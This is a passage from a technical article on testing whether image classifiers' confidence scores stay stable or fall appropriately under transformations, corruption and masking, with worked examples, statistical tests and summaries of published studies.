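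With more than two classes, total variation and the change in the original class's probability can differ. If an image goes from cat 0.90, dog 0.08, fox 0.02 to cat 0.90, dog 0.02, fox 0.08, total variation is 0.06, even though neither the prediction nor its confidence has changed. But tracking only the original class can miss a change in the prediction. If an image goes from cat 0.40, dog 0.35, fox 0.25 to cat 0.40, dog 0.59, fox 0.01, the prediction changes to "dog" while the probability of "cat" stays the same. For a test of confidence, the change in the original class's probability is the easiest measure to interpret, provided the tester also records changes in the predicted class.

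An experiment by Kalita and Singh shows how much movement CD can leave out. They retrained the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network with a dropout rate of 0.9 and left dropout on during testing, so the network's answers were largely random. LS was only 0.249. CS was 0.477 with the usual CD and 0.346 with total variation instead. From these figures, the average change in the top probability works out to about 0.30, and the average total variation to about 0.56.

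All measures based on probabilities compress changes near certainty. With two classes, a fall in the logit margin from 8 to 5 lowers the top probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. A tester who cares about such changes can compare logit margins instead, but margins depend on the scale of the network's logits, so one tolerance won't suit different networks. Kalita and Singh rejected logit changes as a form of CD because they depend on this scale and are unbounded.

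### Effective invariance

A measure can also reward high confidence as well as stability. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, define the effective invariance (EI) of a prediction as

$$\mathrm{EI} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{c \cdot c_i} & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = \hat{y}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A copy's score is the geometric mean of the classifier's confidences for the original and the copy if the predicted class stays the same, and zero if it changes. The four copies of the cat photograph score 0.890, 0.735, 0 and 0.859, an average of 0.621.

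Deng and colleagues argue that JS can mislead because it ignores how confident the classifier is. In one of their illustrations, a classifier keeps its predicted class with high confidence and has an EI of 0.630 and a JS of 0.076. In another, it keeps its predicted class with low confidence and has an EI of 0.112 and a JS of 0.019. By JS, the second case is more invariant, which they consider wrong.

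Whether it is wrong depends on the purpose. Deng and colleagues wanted a quantity that tracks accuracy without needing labels, and EI did this well. They tested 150 networks trained to recognise the thousand classes of ImageNet, using rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to avoid the artifacts of smaller turns. Across the networks, EI's correlation with accuracy was at least 0.91 on each of four test sets. JS's correlation had a magnitude of 0.86 on the standard test set but at most 0.30 on the three harder ones. Neither average confidence nor class agreement alone matched EI on the harder sets.

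EI is the wrong measure, however, for testing whether confidence stays the same. A classifier that gives an ambiguous photograph and its brighter copy exactly 0.60 satisfies the invariance relation exactly, but its EI is only 0.60, lower than the 0.735 of a classifier whose confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.60. A classifier that returns the same class at 0.99 for every input gets a nearly perfect score.

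### From changes to a violation rate

The tester then sets a tolerance and counts any larger change as a violation. With a tolerance of 0.10 on the probability of "cat", the second and third copies are violations. If the tester applied the same tolerance to CD, the photograph as a whole would pass, because its CD is exactly 0.10.

It is clearest to judge one transformation at a time, so that each image contributes one result. Suppose the tester brightens 1,000 photographs and finds 62 violations. The violation rate $\hat{v}$ is 6.2%, but another 1,000 photographs would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

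$$\frac{\hat{v} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{v}(1-\hat{v})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ images and $z = 1.96$, the value for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 4.9% to 7.9%. The classifier passes if the tester decided beforehand to accept a rate of up to 10%, and it fails if the limit was 3%. A limit of 5% lies inside the interval, so the result is undecided. With 4,000 images and the same observed rate, the interval would narrow to 5.5% to 7.0%, and the classifier would fail at the 5% limit.

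The formula assumes that the images are independent. Twenty video frames of one fox carry much less information than photographs of twenty foxes, and six altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs are not 6,000 independent results. A tester who pools the copies can instead use a bootstrap, which involves drawing 1,000 photographs at random with replacement, keeping all copies of each photograph together, and recomputing the rate. Repeating this many times shows how much the rate varies.

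Default pass criteria in testing software can be far too lenient. Giskard's *Metamorphic tests*, the documentation of a library for testing models, describes an invariance test that a classifier passes by default if more than half of its predictions keep their class. A classifier could change its answer on 499 of 1,000 brightened photographs and still pass. The test also checks only labels, so a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.51 would not affect the result.

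### Where the tolerance comes from

Testers can base the tolerance on how people use the score. If a clinic would handle scores of 0.90 and 0.85 the same way but scores of 0.90 and 0.75 differently, a tolerance between 0.05 and 0.15 is reasonable.

The tester can also set the tolerance from data, by taking a version of the classifier already in use, transforming a separate set of calibration images, sorting the changes in confidence by size and picking a high one. With 199 calibration images, the 190th smallest change suits a 5% violation rate. If a new image comes from the same source, its change is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the tolerance only if it takes one of the ten highest places, which has a probability of 5%.

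Kalita and Singh used this rule, without labels, to set a threshold on how far the transformations move the logits. They drew 1,000 calibration images for each run and checked the threshold on new images. At the 5% level, the share of new images above the threshold exceeded the allowed share by more than ordinary sampling error in 6 of 84 runs, compared with about four expected by chance alone.

The calibration images must be separate from the images used to judge the classifier, or about 5% of the latter will exceed the tolerance by construction. Even with separate images, the expected rate is about 5% if the tester sets the tolerance on the same classifier, however stable its confidence is. The tester can use such a tolerance to detect whether a new version or a new camera has made confidence less stable, but not to show that the original version was stable enough, because that depends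 on how the score is used.

The choice of tolerance alone can also determine the result. Kalita and Singh compared the accuracy and mean CS of 16 convolutional networks. They called a network "consistency-dominant" if its mean CS exceeded its accuracy by more than the tolerance, meaning that its predictions agreed with each other noticeably more than with the true labels.

| Tolerance | Networks called consistency-dominant |
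|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15 of 16 |
| 0.05 | 11 of 16 |
| 0.10 | 4 of 16 |

The networks are the same in every row. Kalita and Singh fixed the three tolerances before examining the test results, but they had no independent evidence for any of them and treat the label as purely descriptive. A tester without a strong reason for one tolerance should report the violation rate at several. In the cat example, three of the four copies violate a tolerance of 0.05, two violate 0.10 and one violates 0.35.

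### Testing the mean for no change

Besides counting violations, the tester can check whether mean confidence stayed the same. A common mistake is to run an ordinary significance test and treat "no significant difference" as a pass. With few images, even a real change will usually not be significant, so using fewer images would make the test easier to pass.

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming no change, but an equivalence test starts by assuming that mean confidence changes too much. The tester chooses a limit, such as 0.10 in either direction. The classifier passes only if one test rules out a mean fall of 0.10 or more and a second test rules out a mean rise of 0.10 or more.

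Suppose confidence falls by 0.03 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images.

| Images | Standard error | Ordinary test for a difference | Equivalence test, window ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.03 / 0.040 = 0.75, not significant | 0.07 / 0.040 = 1.75, below the required 1.86: not passed |
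| 400 | 0.006 | 0.03 / 0.006 = 5.0, significant | 0.07 / 0.006 = 11.7: passed |

The 0.07 is the distance from the observed fall to the edge of the window. With nine images, the ordinary test finds no difference, but a fall of more than 0.10 remains plausible. With 400 images, there is clearly a fall, and it is clearly smaller than 0.10. Giskard offers equivalence tests of this kind with the same default window, described as a total width of 0.2.

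An equivalence test on the mean cannot replace the violation rate. If brightening raised confidence by 0.30 on half the images and lowered it by 0.30 on the other half, the mean would not change, but every image would violate the invariance relation.

### Testing the mean for a fall

The decrease relation is about mean confidence, so the tester needs the signed change on each image, not its absolute size. A paired test uses the difference between each image's two scores, which removes the variation between easy and hard images. Suppose blurring 200 photographs lowers mean confidence by 0.03. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 both before and after, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.020 and a t-value of 1.5, which isn't significant. The paired test gives a standard error of 0.0106 and a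 t-value of 2.8, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.003.

Giskard provides the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and compares the ranks of the falls with those of the rises. The Wilcoxon test is less affected by extreme values, but it doesn't test the mean. If nine images each rise by 0.01 and one falls by 0.50, the mean falls by 0.041. Yet the rises have a rank total of 45 and the fall only 10, so the ranks indicate a rise. Since an ideal classifier's guarantee applies to the mean, the t-test fits the decrease relation better. A bootstrap of the mean is a good alternative when the differences are very skewed.

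Counting the images on which confidence falls is even worse. Giskard's basic decrease test tracks the probability of one chosen class and requires it to fall on more than half of the images. The ideal classifier in the earlier example of three blurred images would fail this test, because the probability of "cat" rose on two of them.

A statistically significant fall in confidence can also be too small to matter. With 100,000 images and the same spread, a mean fall of only 0.001 has a t-value of 2.1. The tester should therefore set a minimum fall in advance and require the data to show a larger one.

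### Testing many transformations

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier satisfies the invariance relation for 20 transformations and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

Holm's procedure limits this overall chance to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose six transformations give these p-values for a violation rate above the limit:

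| p-value | Holm's threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | Failure |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | Failure |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | Not established, stop here |
| 0.030 | | Not established |
| 0.200 | | Not established |
| 0.600 | | Not established |

Four of the p-values are below 0.05, but only two still count as failures after the correction. Kalita and Singh use the same procedure when they compare confidence scores with each other.

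The correction is unnecessary when the classifier must pass every test and a small p-value counts as a pass, as in the equivalence and decrease tests. A classifier that truly fails on one transformation can then pass overall only by wrongly passing that transformation's test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This limit no longer holds if the tester runs 20 decrease tests and reports only the ones that succeeded.

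### Patterns across transformation strengths

Pooling results from different strengths of one transformation can hide where confidence becomes unstable. The doctoral thesis *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) gives the example of a model that performs well on rotations below 10 degrees and poorly on larger ones. Its average score is low, but the model may still be usable where cameras tilt only slightly.

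Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, had earlier proposed a test that keeps the strengths apart. They apply 31 strengths of a transformation, such as every whole degree from −15 to 15, and compare each strength with every other. If $c(t_i(x))$ is the top-class confidence on image $x$ at strength $i$, the difference between strengths $i$ and $j$ is the root mean square over the test images:

$$\delta_{ij} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\bigl(c(t_i(x)) - c(t_j(x))\bigr)^2\bigr]}$$

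The 31 × 31 values form a grid that Liao and colleagues call a variance matrix and display as a coloured image. The diagonal is zero, and for a well-behaved network the values grow smoothly away from it. Other patterns point to particular faults. If confidence is 0.90 on upright images and 0.60 at both −15 and 15 degrees, the upright images differ from both extremes by 0.30, but the extremes don't differ from each other. An abrupt jump suggests that the network mishandles one transformation strength. A grid that divides into blocks suggests that the network responds differently to, for example, darkening and brightening.

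Liao and colleagues built such grids for 600 convolutional networks trained under varied and sometimes deliberately flawed conditions. They measured the confidence output and the signals in the last two convolutional layers. Three machine-learning professionals used the grids to label each network as invariant or not, with fairly high agreement (Cohen's kappa between 0.76 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Liao's team then extracted 80 features per network and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the majority label. The baseline score was based on whether the predicted class stayed the same at every strength.

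| Networks tested for | Random forest | Label-based baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 76.7% |
| Rotation, MNIST | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 79.3% |
| Scaling, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 78.7% |

The comparison favours the random forest because it received features of the same grids that the professionals looked at, while the baseline did not. The results show that a program can imitate the professionals' reading of the grids, but not that the networks the professionals called invariant have more reliable confidence scores.

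Twelve networks with nearly the same score on the baseline provide better evidence for looking at the whole grid. Their grids differed visibly, and the professionals labelled some invariant and others not. But like CD, the grid at the confidence output compares top probabilities without regard to class, so cat at 0.90 and dog at 0.90 count as identical. A tester can fix this by tracking the original class's probability, and can then plot the violation rate at each strength next to the grid.

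### Testing the training program instead

Some metamorphic tests of classifiers instead look for programming errors in the code that trains and runs the network, as in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (Rehman and Izurieta, 2025). Training starts from random values, so two correct runs on the same data give slightly different networks, and a difference between single runs doesn't prove that the code has an error. Dwarakanath and colleagues had avoided this variation by fixing the random numbers, but that doesn't always work on graphics processors.

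To test two programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, Rehman and Izurieta compared groups of networks. They defined seven changes to the images: blurring, sharpening, flipping, mirroring, rotating by 180 degrees, adding a small rectangle near the border and scattering dots over the image. For each change, they trained 30 networks on the original X-rays and 30 on X-rays that had all undergone the change. This gave them two sets of 30 predictions for each test image. They compared the two sets in four ways: by majority vote, by a chi-square or Fisher's exact test on the number of predictions for each class, and by a t-test and a permutation test on the predicted probabilities.

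Comparing mean probabilities can reveal a change in confidence that doesn't show up in a vote. In an example from the paper, six networks trained on the original images give one class probabilities between 0.71 and 0.79, and six trained on altered images give it probabilities between 0.51 and 0.57. There are only two classes, so all twelve networks choose the same one and the vote is the same for both groups, but the mean probability falls from 0.74 to 0.53.

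Rehman and Izurieta planted seven faults in each program, and the seven changes together caught six of them, whichever statistical method they used. The methods differed more with a single change, which caught between zero and five of a program's seven faults by majority vote and between three and six by t-test.

Some of that extra sensitivity could be false alarms. Rehman and Izurieta test each of the 624 test images separately at the 5% level. Without a correction, a fault-free program would produce about 31 significant differences by chance, on average. They checked beforehand that the changes had no significant effect on the accuracy of the fault-free programs, but accuracy can stay the same even when the differences for individual images are significant.

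Although two of the four methods use probabilities, the procedure doesn't test the confidence of an already trained classifier. The networks in the second group were trained on altered X-rays, including upside-down ones. A classifier already in use has not had this training, so its confidence on an upside-down X-ray may be quite different.

One planted fault in each program went undetected. The networks trained with it gave every test image the same class and probabilities, so changing the images could not affect the output. A trained classifier with this fault would also have an LS of 1, a CD of 0, and a violation rate of zero at any tolerance.

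## Checking that confidence falls as inputs get harder

A severity test applies one transformation at several strengths, from barely visible to severe, and records mean confidence at each one. If the original images have correct labels, the tester can record accuracy as well. This takes no extra labelling, because a blurred fox is still a fox. Suppose a tester blurs 1,000 labelled animal photographs at five strengths and gets these results:

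| Strength of blur | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Confidence falls at every step, so the decrease relation holds. But accuracy falls by 0.30 and confidence by only 0.11. Someone who trusted the scores would expect 200 errors among the most blurred photographs, but the classifier makes 400.

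### Direction and size

The test therefore requires mean confidence to fall, and to fall about as far as accuracy does. The classifier in the table meets only the first requirement.

To apply the second criterion, the tester computes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy at each strength $s$:

$$g(s) = \overline{c}(s) - \mathrm{acc}(s)$$

The classifier is over-confident when the gap is positive and under-confident when it is negative. The growth of the gap, $g(s) - g(0)$, is the part of the accuracy loss not matched by a fall in confidence. At the strongest blur, this growth is 0.19. The gap can be computed without bins, and its absolute value is a lower bound on the expected calibration error (ECE).

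The growth also has sampling error. If no wrong prediction became right, the standard error of the accuracy loss is $\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.70 / 1000}$, or about 0.015, so a growth of 0.19 is far too large to be due to chance. A growth of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, and the tester would need several thousand photographs to confirm that it was not.

### Rises and plateaus

A rise in confidence from one strength to the next is not always a fault. An ideal classifier's mean confidence cannot rise if the stronger version can be made from the weaker one, as when the tester crops a photograph further, but it can rise if the stronger version can't be made that way. In a test of satellite-image classifiers, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) imitates motion blur by averaging 3, 5, 9, 15 or 21 neighbouring pixels. If an image has stripes made of one white pixel and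 two black ones, repeated across it, any three neighbours average one third, so the weakest blur erases the stripes. Any five average 0.4 or 0.2, depending on where they begin, so faint stripes survive the second blur. A classifier that relied on the stripes could rightly be more confident at the second strength, and its accuracy would rise too.

With ten equally common classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can't fall below 0.1 and guessing is right 10% of the time, so confidence and accuracy should both level off near 0.1 once the images are too degraded to recognize. If confidence levels off at 0.8 while accuracy keeps falling, the score has stopped responding to the damage.

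Schmidt and Stober (2024), in *Tilt your Head*, found rises in confidence that are harder to justify. Their method straightens a rotated image by trying many rotations and keeping the one that makes the classifier most confident, which works only if confidence peaks when the image is upright. They averaged two confidence measures over the test images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both measures rose again towards the ends of the range of transformations. Some 90° rotations raised confidence, and so did enlarging images until they were pixelated or shrinking them until they disappeared. They attribute the rise at 90° to the clothes all being aligned the same way, so that turned images strongly activate the network's horizontal edge detectors.

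Both measures differ from the MSP. One is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. For the fox photograph, whose three logits were 3.2, 1.7 and −0.4, it is ln 30.68, or 3.42. Adding 1 to every logit would raise this measure to 4.42 but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a rise in it is weak evidence of a change in the MSP. The other measure uses averaged class probabilities from Monte Carlo dropout, so it is closer to the MSP and better evidence here.

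Turning a square image by 90° moves its pixels without losing any, so there is no lost information that would require confidence to fall. Shrinking a garment until it disappears does destroy the evidence, so a rise in confidence there is a clear failure. Unfamiliar positions still make these classifiers much less accurate. When Schmidt and Stober rotated, scaled and sheared the clothing images at random, a plain convolutional network got only 26% of them right. A tester who stopped at mild rotations could have seen confidence fall and missed its rise at larger ones.

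### What image classifiers do under growing corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known early severity test, which applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew stronger. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the corrupted versions of each dataset.

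| Confidence from | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, helped least where the corruption was strongest. The blurred animal photographs suggest that this is because no single temperature suits both clean and heavily blurred images. For simplicity, suppose there are only two classes and every photograph has the mean confidence for its strength of blur. A temperature of 1.05 corrects the clean photographs from 0.91 to 0.90, but it lowers the most blurred ones only from 0.80 to 0.79. Lowering those to 0.60 requires a temperature of 3.4, which would reduce confidence on the clean photographs to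 0.66.

More recent networks can fail the same test badly. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They left each encoder unchanged, trained only a final layer on clean images, and then corrupted the test images of four aerial and satellite datasets. Averaged over encoders and datasets, accuracy fell as follows:

| Corruption | Clean | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
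|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

For almost every encoder, confidence exceeded accuracy, and the gap grew as the corruption got stronger. Under the heaviest cloud, the encoders' ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Motion blur reduced accuracy much less, and 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2 at strength 3.

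Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoders would be poorly calibrated on corrupted ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again under cloud at strength 3, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07. A single value of tau is imprecise with only 16 encoders, but the agreement fell in the same way for all three corruptions.

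Under corruption, encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more over-confident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. Their representations also changed less, although they lost as much task-relevant information. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that satellite pretraining favors features that are insensitive to disturbances, which keeps the logits, and so the confidence, roughly constant. Their evidence is correlational. If they are right, the same property could lead a classifier to pass invariance tests under mild changes but fail severity tests under strong ones, so a tester should run both.

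Good class discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration on corrupted inputs either. *CRS-Bench* (2026) reports that medical image encoders' losses in discrimination and in calibration under corruption were only moderately correlated, at 0.63. On a set of skin images, MedGemma and MedSigLIP still separated the classes well, but their ECEs rose by 0.113 and 0.094.

### Networks that start under-confident

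Some newer networks seem to reverse the trend. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. As the corruption got stronger, ECE rose for the three older designs but fell for the three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), even though these also became less accurate.

The newer networks started out under-confident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of clean images and had an ECE of 0.094, which puts its mean confidence near 0.77. Suppose a corruption lowered both accuracy and confidence to 0.60. Confidence minus accuracy would go from −0.09 to zero, even though accuracy had dropped by 0.26 and confidence by only 0.17. Confidence would have fallen too little, as it did for the blurred animal photographs, but the initial under-confidence would have offset the difference. Hekler and colleagues give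 this explanation for the falling ECE, but they also found that confidence shifted less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones.

A tester should therefore report both the gap at each strength and how much it grows. The average score is right where the gap is near zero, but if the gap grows a lot, the score won't stay right when conditions change. Correcting the initial under-confidence can even make calibration worse at high strengths. With temperature scaling fitted on clean images, EVA's ECE was higher than with no correction, by 0.018 at strength 4 and 0.034 at strength 5.

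The advantage of the newer networks also depended on the data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, the ECE rose with the classification error under corruption, as it did for the older designs. They suspect the earlier result came from extensive pretraining on images similar to ImageNet's, not from the architectures.

### Confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same

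Most severity tests change one property of the image at a time. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) changed two properties at once so that their effects on accuracy cancelled. In one task, a network had to judge whether a group of striped patches tilted clockwise or counterclockwise on average. Higher contrast made the judgement easier, and more variation among the tilts made it harder. Raising both together increases what psychologists call stimulus energy.

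Shekhar and Rahnev ran three such tasks on three convolutional architectures, with 25 trained copies of each. They chose the settings so that accuracy stayed near 70% at all three energy levels. Confidence still rose with energy for every architecture in every task and was above 0.9 in most cases. The effect remained after temperature scaling.

Confidence rises because the networks' outputs move further from zero. Suppose a positive output means "clockwise" and a negative one "counterclockwise". Suppose also that the outputs are normally distributed, with an average of 1 for clockwise images, an average of −1 for counterclockwise ones, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. Then 69% of outputs have the correct sign. Doubling the averages and the standard deviation leaves this at 69%, but every output is now twice as far from zero. An output of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.73 and an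 output of 2 to 0.88, so confidence rises although the classifier is no better at the task. Shekhar and Rahnev measured both changes in the networks, with the average outputs for the two classes moving apart and the outputs within each class spreading out.

The same could happen when a camera amplifies a dim scene, since this strengthens both the signal and the noise. A tester who expects changes to occur together in use should apply them together, because testing contrast and noise separately would not show how their combination affects the score.

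People's confidence can't be the standard for the network's confidence. In two of the three tasks, earlier experiments found that people also become more confident at higher energy without becoming more accurate. In a fourth task, judging the average colour of eight patches, higher energy makes people less confident, but Shekhar and Rahnev found that it made the networks more confident.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

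One might expect a network's probabilities to even out as an input moves away from everything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks does the opposite. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If a network consists of ReLUs, convolutions and other layers built from straight-line pieces, its inputs divide into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. In region $l$, the logits are

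$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l,$$

where $V^l$ is a matrix with one row per class and $a^l$ is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability $p_k$ satisfies

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty.$$

In other words, multiplying the input by a large enough number makes the network as confident as one likes.

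The proof follows the straight line from the origin through $x$. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ increases. Since no two rows are identical, for almost every direction one class has the highest rate. Its lead over every other class grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

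Suppose there are two classes, and in the final region the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" is $0.5\alpha - 1$:

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Difference in logits | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | dog | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | cat | 0.98 |
| 20 | 9 | cat | 0.9999 |

As the multiplier grows, confidence falls and then rises, so a test that stopped at a multiplier of 2 would miss the rise. Temperature scaling only delays the rise, because the gap between the top logit and the others still grows without limit after being divided by a constant.

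The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary images, whose pixel values have a maximum. To check how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then moved the values back into the permitted range.

| Trained on | Median multiplier needed | Share still above 95% confidence once back in range |
|---|---|---|
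| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The limit on pixel values therefore gave little protection. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training the networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median multiplier rose to 45.3 and the share in the last column fell to 3.4%, with no loss of accuracy on normal images. But the retrained networks still reached 99.9% confidence at large enough multipliers, as the theorem implies.

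The theorem shows that confidence can rise far from the training data, but it does not predict the outcome of a particular severity test. Strong brightening moves an image outwards along the line in the proof, at least until its pixels reach their maximum. The theorem doesn't apply to blurring, which evens out neighbouring pixels, or to networks that aren't piecewise linear, such as transformers with their attention layers.

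### When a change is harder only for people

A photograph can become harder for people to classify without becoming harder for the network. Suppose a classifier shrinks every photograph to 224 pixels across. Slightly blurring an original 4,000 pixels wide then removes detail that the shrinking would have removed anyway. The blur may make an animal in the full photograph harder for people to identify, but it barely changes the network's input, so there is no reason to expect the network's confidence to fall. Conversely, compression that people barely notice may hide a texture that the network depends on.

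Accuracy on labelled images settles which case applies. Ovadia and colleagues build this condition into their own expectation: they want a model to become less certain as the corruption grows, provided that the corruption lowers accuracy. For a classifier that starts out well calibrated, the possible results read as follows:

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls about as far | The score follows the difficulty |
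| Falls | Falls less, stays level or rises | Over-confidence grows |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The change was no harder for this classifier |
| Unchanged | Falls | Under-confidence grows |

The third row fails the decrease relation, but nothing is wrong with the score. The tester should choose a stronger setting or another transformation and run the test again.

Without labels, the tester can check only whether confidence rises, falls or stays flat, and a flat curve could match the second or third row. A rise is more suspicious but not conclusive, since blurring a grainy photograph can rightly raise confidence. In either case, labelling a few hundred of the original images would settle the question.

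The classifier's answers should still be scored against the original labels, even when the images are too corrupted for anyone to recognise. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a blur turns them all into the same grey square. Any fixed answer is right half the time, so the correct confidence is 0.50. A classifier that answers "cat" with 0.95 confidence on every square is over-confident by 0.45.

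## Removing the evidence and checking that confidence drops

Covering one part of a photograph at a time can show which part a classifier relies on. Blur and noise can't show this because they degrade the whole image. Painting a grey rectangle over the fox removes the best evidence, so confidence should fall. If the tester paints over the woodland instead, the fox is still visible and the classifier should still answer "fox".

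### A paired test for object and background

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, turned these expectations into two relations:

- **Object masked:** the predicted class should change, or stay the same with lower certainty.
- **Background masked:** the predicted class should stay the same.

Certainty here means the probability of the predicted class minus that of the second most probable class. For fox 0.80, dog 0.18 and cat 0.02, it is 0.62. Certainty can rise even when the MSP falls. For example, if masking the object changes the probabilities from fox 0.60, dog 0.39 and cat 0.01 to fox 0.50, dog 0.25 and cat 0.25, the MSP falls by 0.10, but certainty rises from 0.21 to 0.25, so the prediction violates the first relation.

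Both relations are lenient. The first is satisfied by any drop in confidence, so a classifier passes if its confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.98 when the fox disappears. The second checks only the class, not the confidence.

Tian and colleagues located the object using annotations that come with the datasets. ImageNet provides a rectangle around the object. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several labels per photograph, provides outlines. For each relation, they made three copies of the image, filling the object or the background with black in one, grey in another and white in the third. They counted a violation only if at least two copies broke the relation. They also tried software that fills a hole with plausible scenery, but it left parts of the object visible and took about 15 seconds per image.

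The choice of colour affects individual results. Tian and colleagues repeated the test on one network with fifteen colours, counting a prediction as a violation only if it violated the relation with at least eight of them. Of the 232 predictions that had violated the object relation with three colours, 63 no longer did. Tian and colleagues consider three colours sufficient because the two sets of results were strongly associated. Using three is reasonable for estimating the rate of violations, but less so for judging a single photograph.

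### How often networks violated the relations

Tian and colleagues tested 18 networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and three on 40,504 COCO photographs. They first looked only at correct predictions, because a wrongly predicted object may not be in the picture. The table gives the share of correct predictions that violated each relation, from the network with the lowest share to the one with the highest.

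| Dataset | Object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.63% to 2.00% | 8.79% to 18.83% |
| COCO | 4.71% to 5.49% | 24.38% to 34.91% |

The COCO rates are not directly comparable with the others because a COCO prediction is a set of labels. Losing or gaining a single label when the background is removed counts as a violation. When the objects are removed and the set stays the same, certainty must fall for every label in it.

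On ImageNet, the most accurate network, NASNetLarge, had the highest rate of object violations and the lowest rate of background violations. Across the 18 networks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the rate of object violations and −0.90 with the rate of background violations. Perhaps the more accurate networks make better use of both the object and its surroundings, and so can classify an image from either one alone.

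Violations were more common for small objects. Tian and colleagues suspect that networks rely more on the background when the object is small. But masking a small object leaves nearly the whole photograph intact, while masking its background leaves only a small patch surrounded by solid colour. The amount of image removed could therefore explain part of the pattern.

Two graduate students inspected samples of the violations. The object had fully disappeared in only 64.1% of 654 ImageNet cases from three networks. Most of the others showed a second object of the same class outside the rectangle, such as more sweets in a sweet shop. For the background relation, 96.4% of 1,069 cases were as intended. Tian and colleagues call these figures the precision of their test, but the figures measure only how often the mask covered the right thing. The network may not have relied on the background even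 when the mask was correct, because an unfamiliar image, such as a bird in a solid black frame, may also change its answer.

### Violations and wrong predictions

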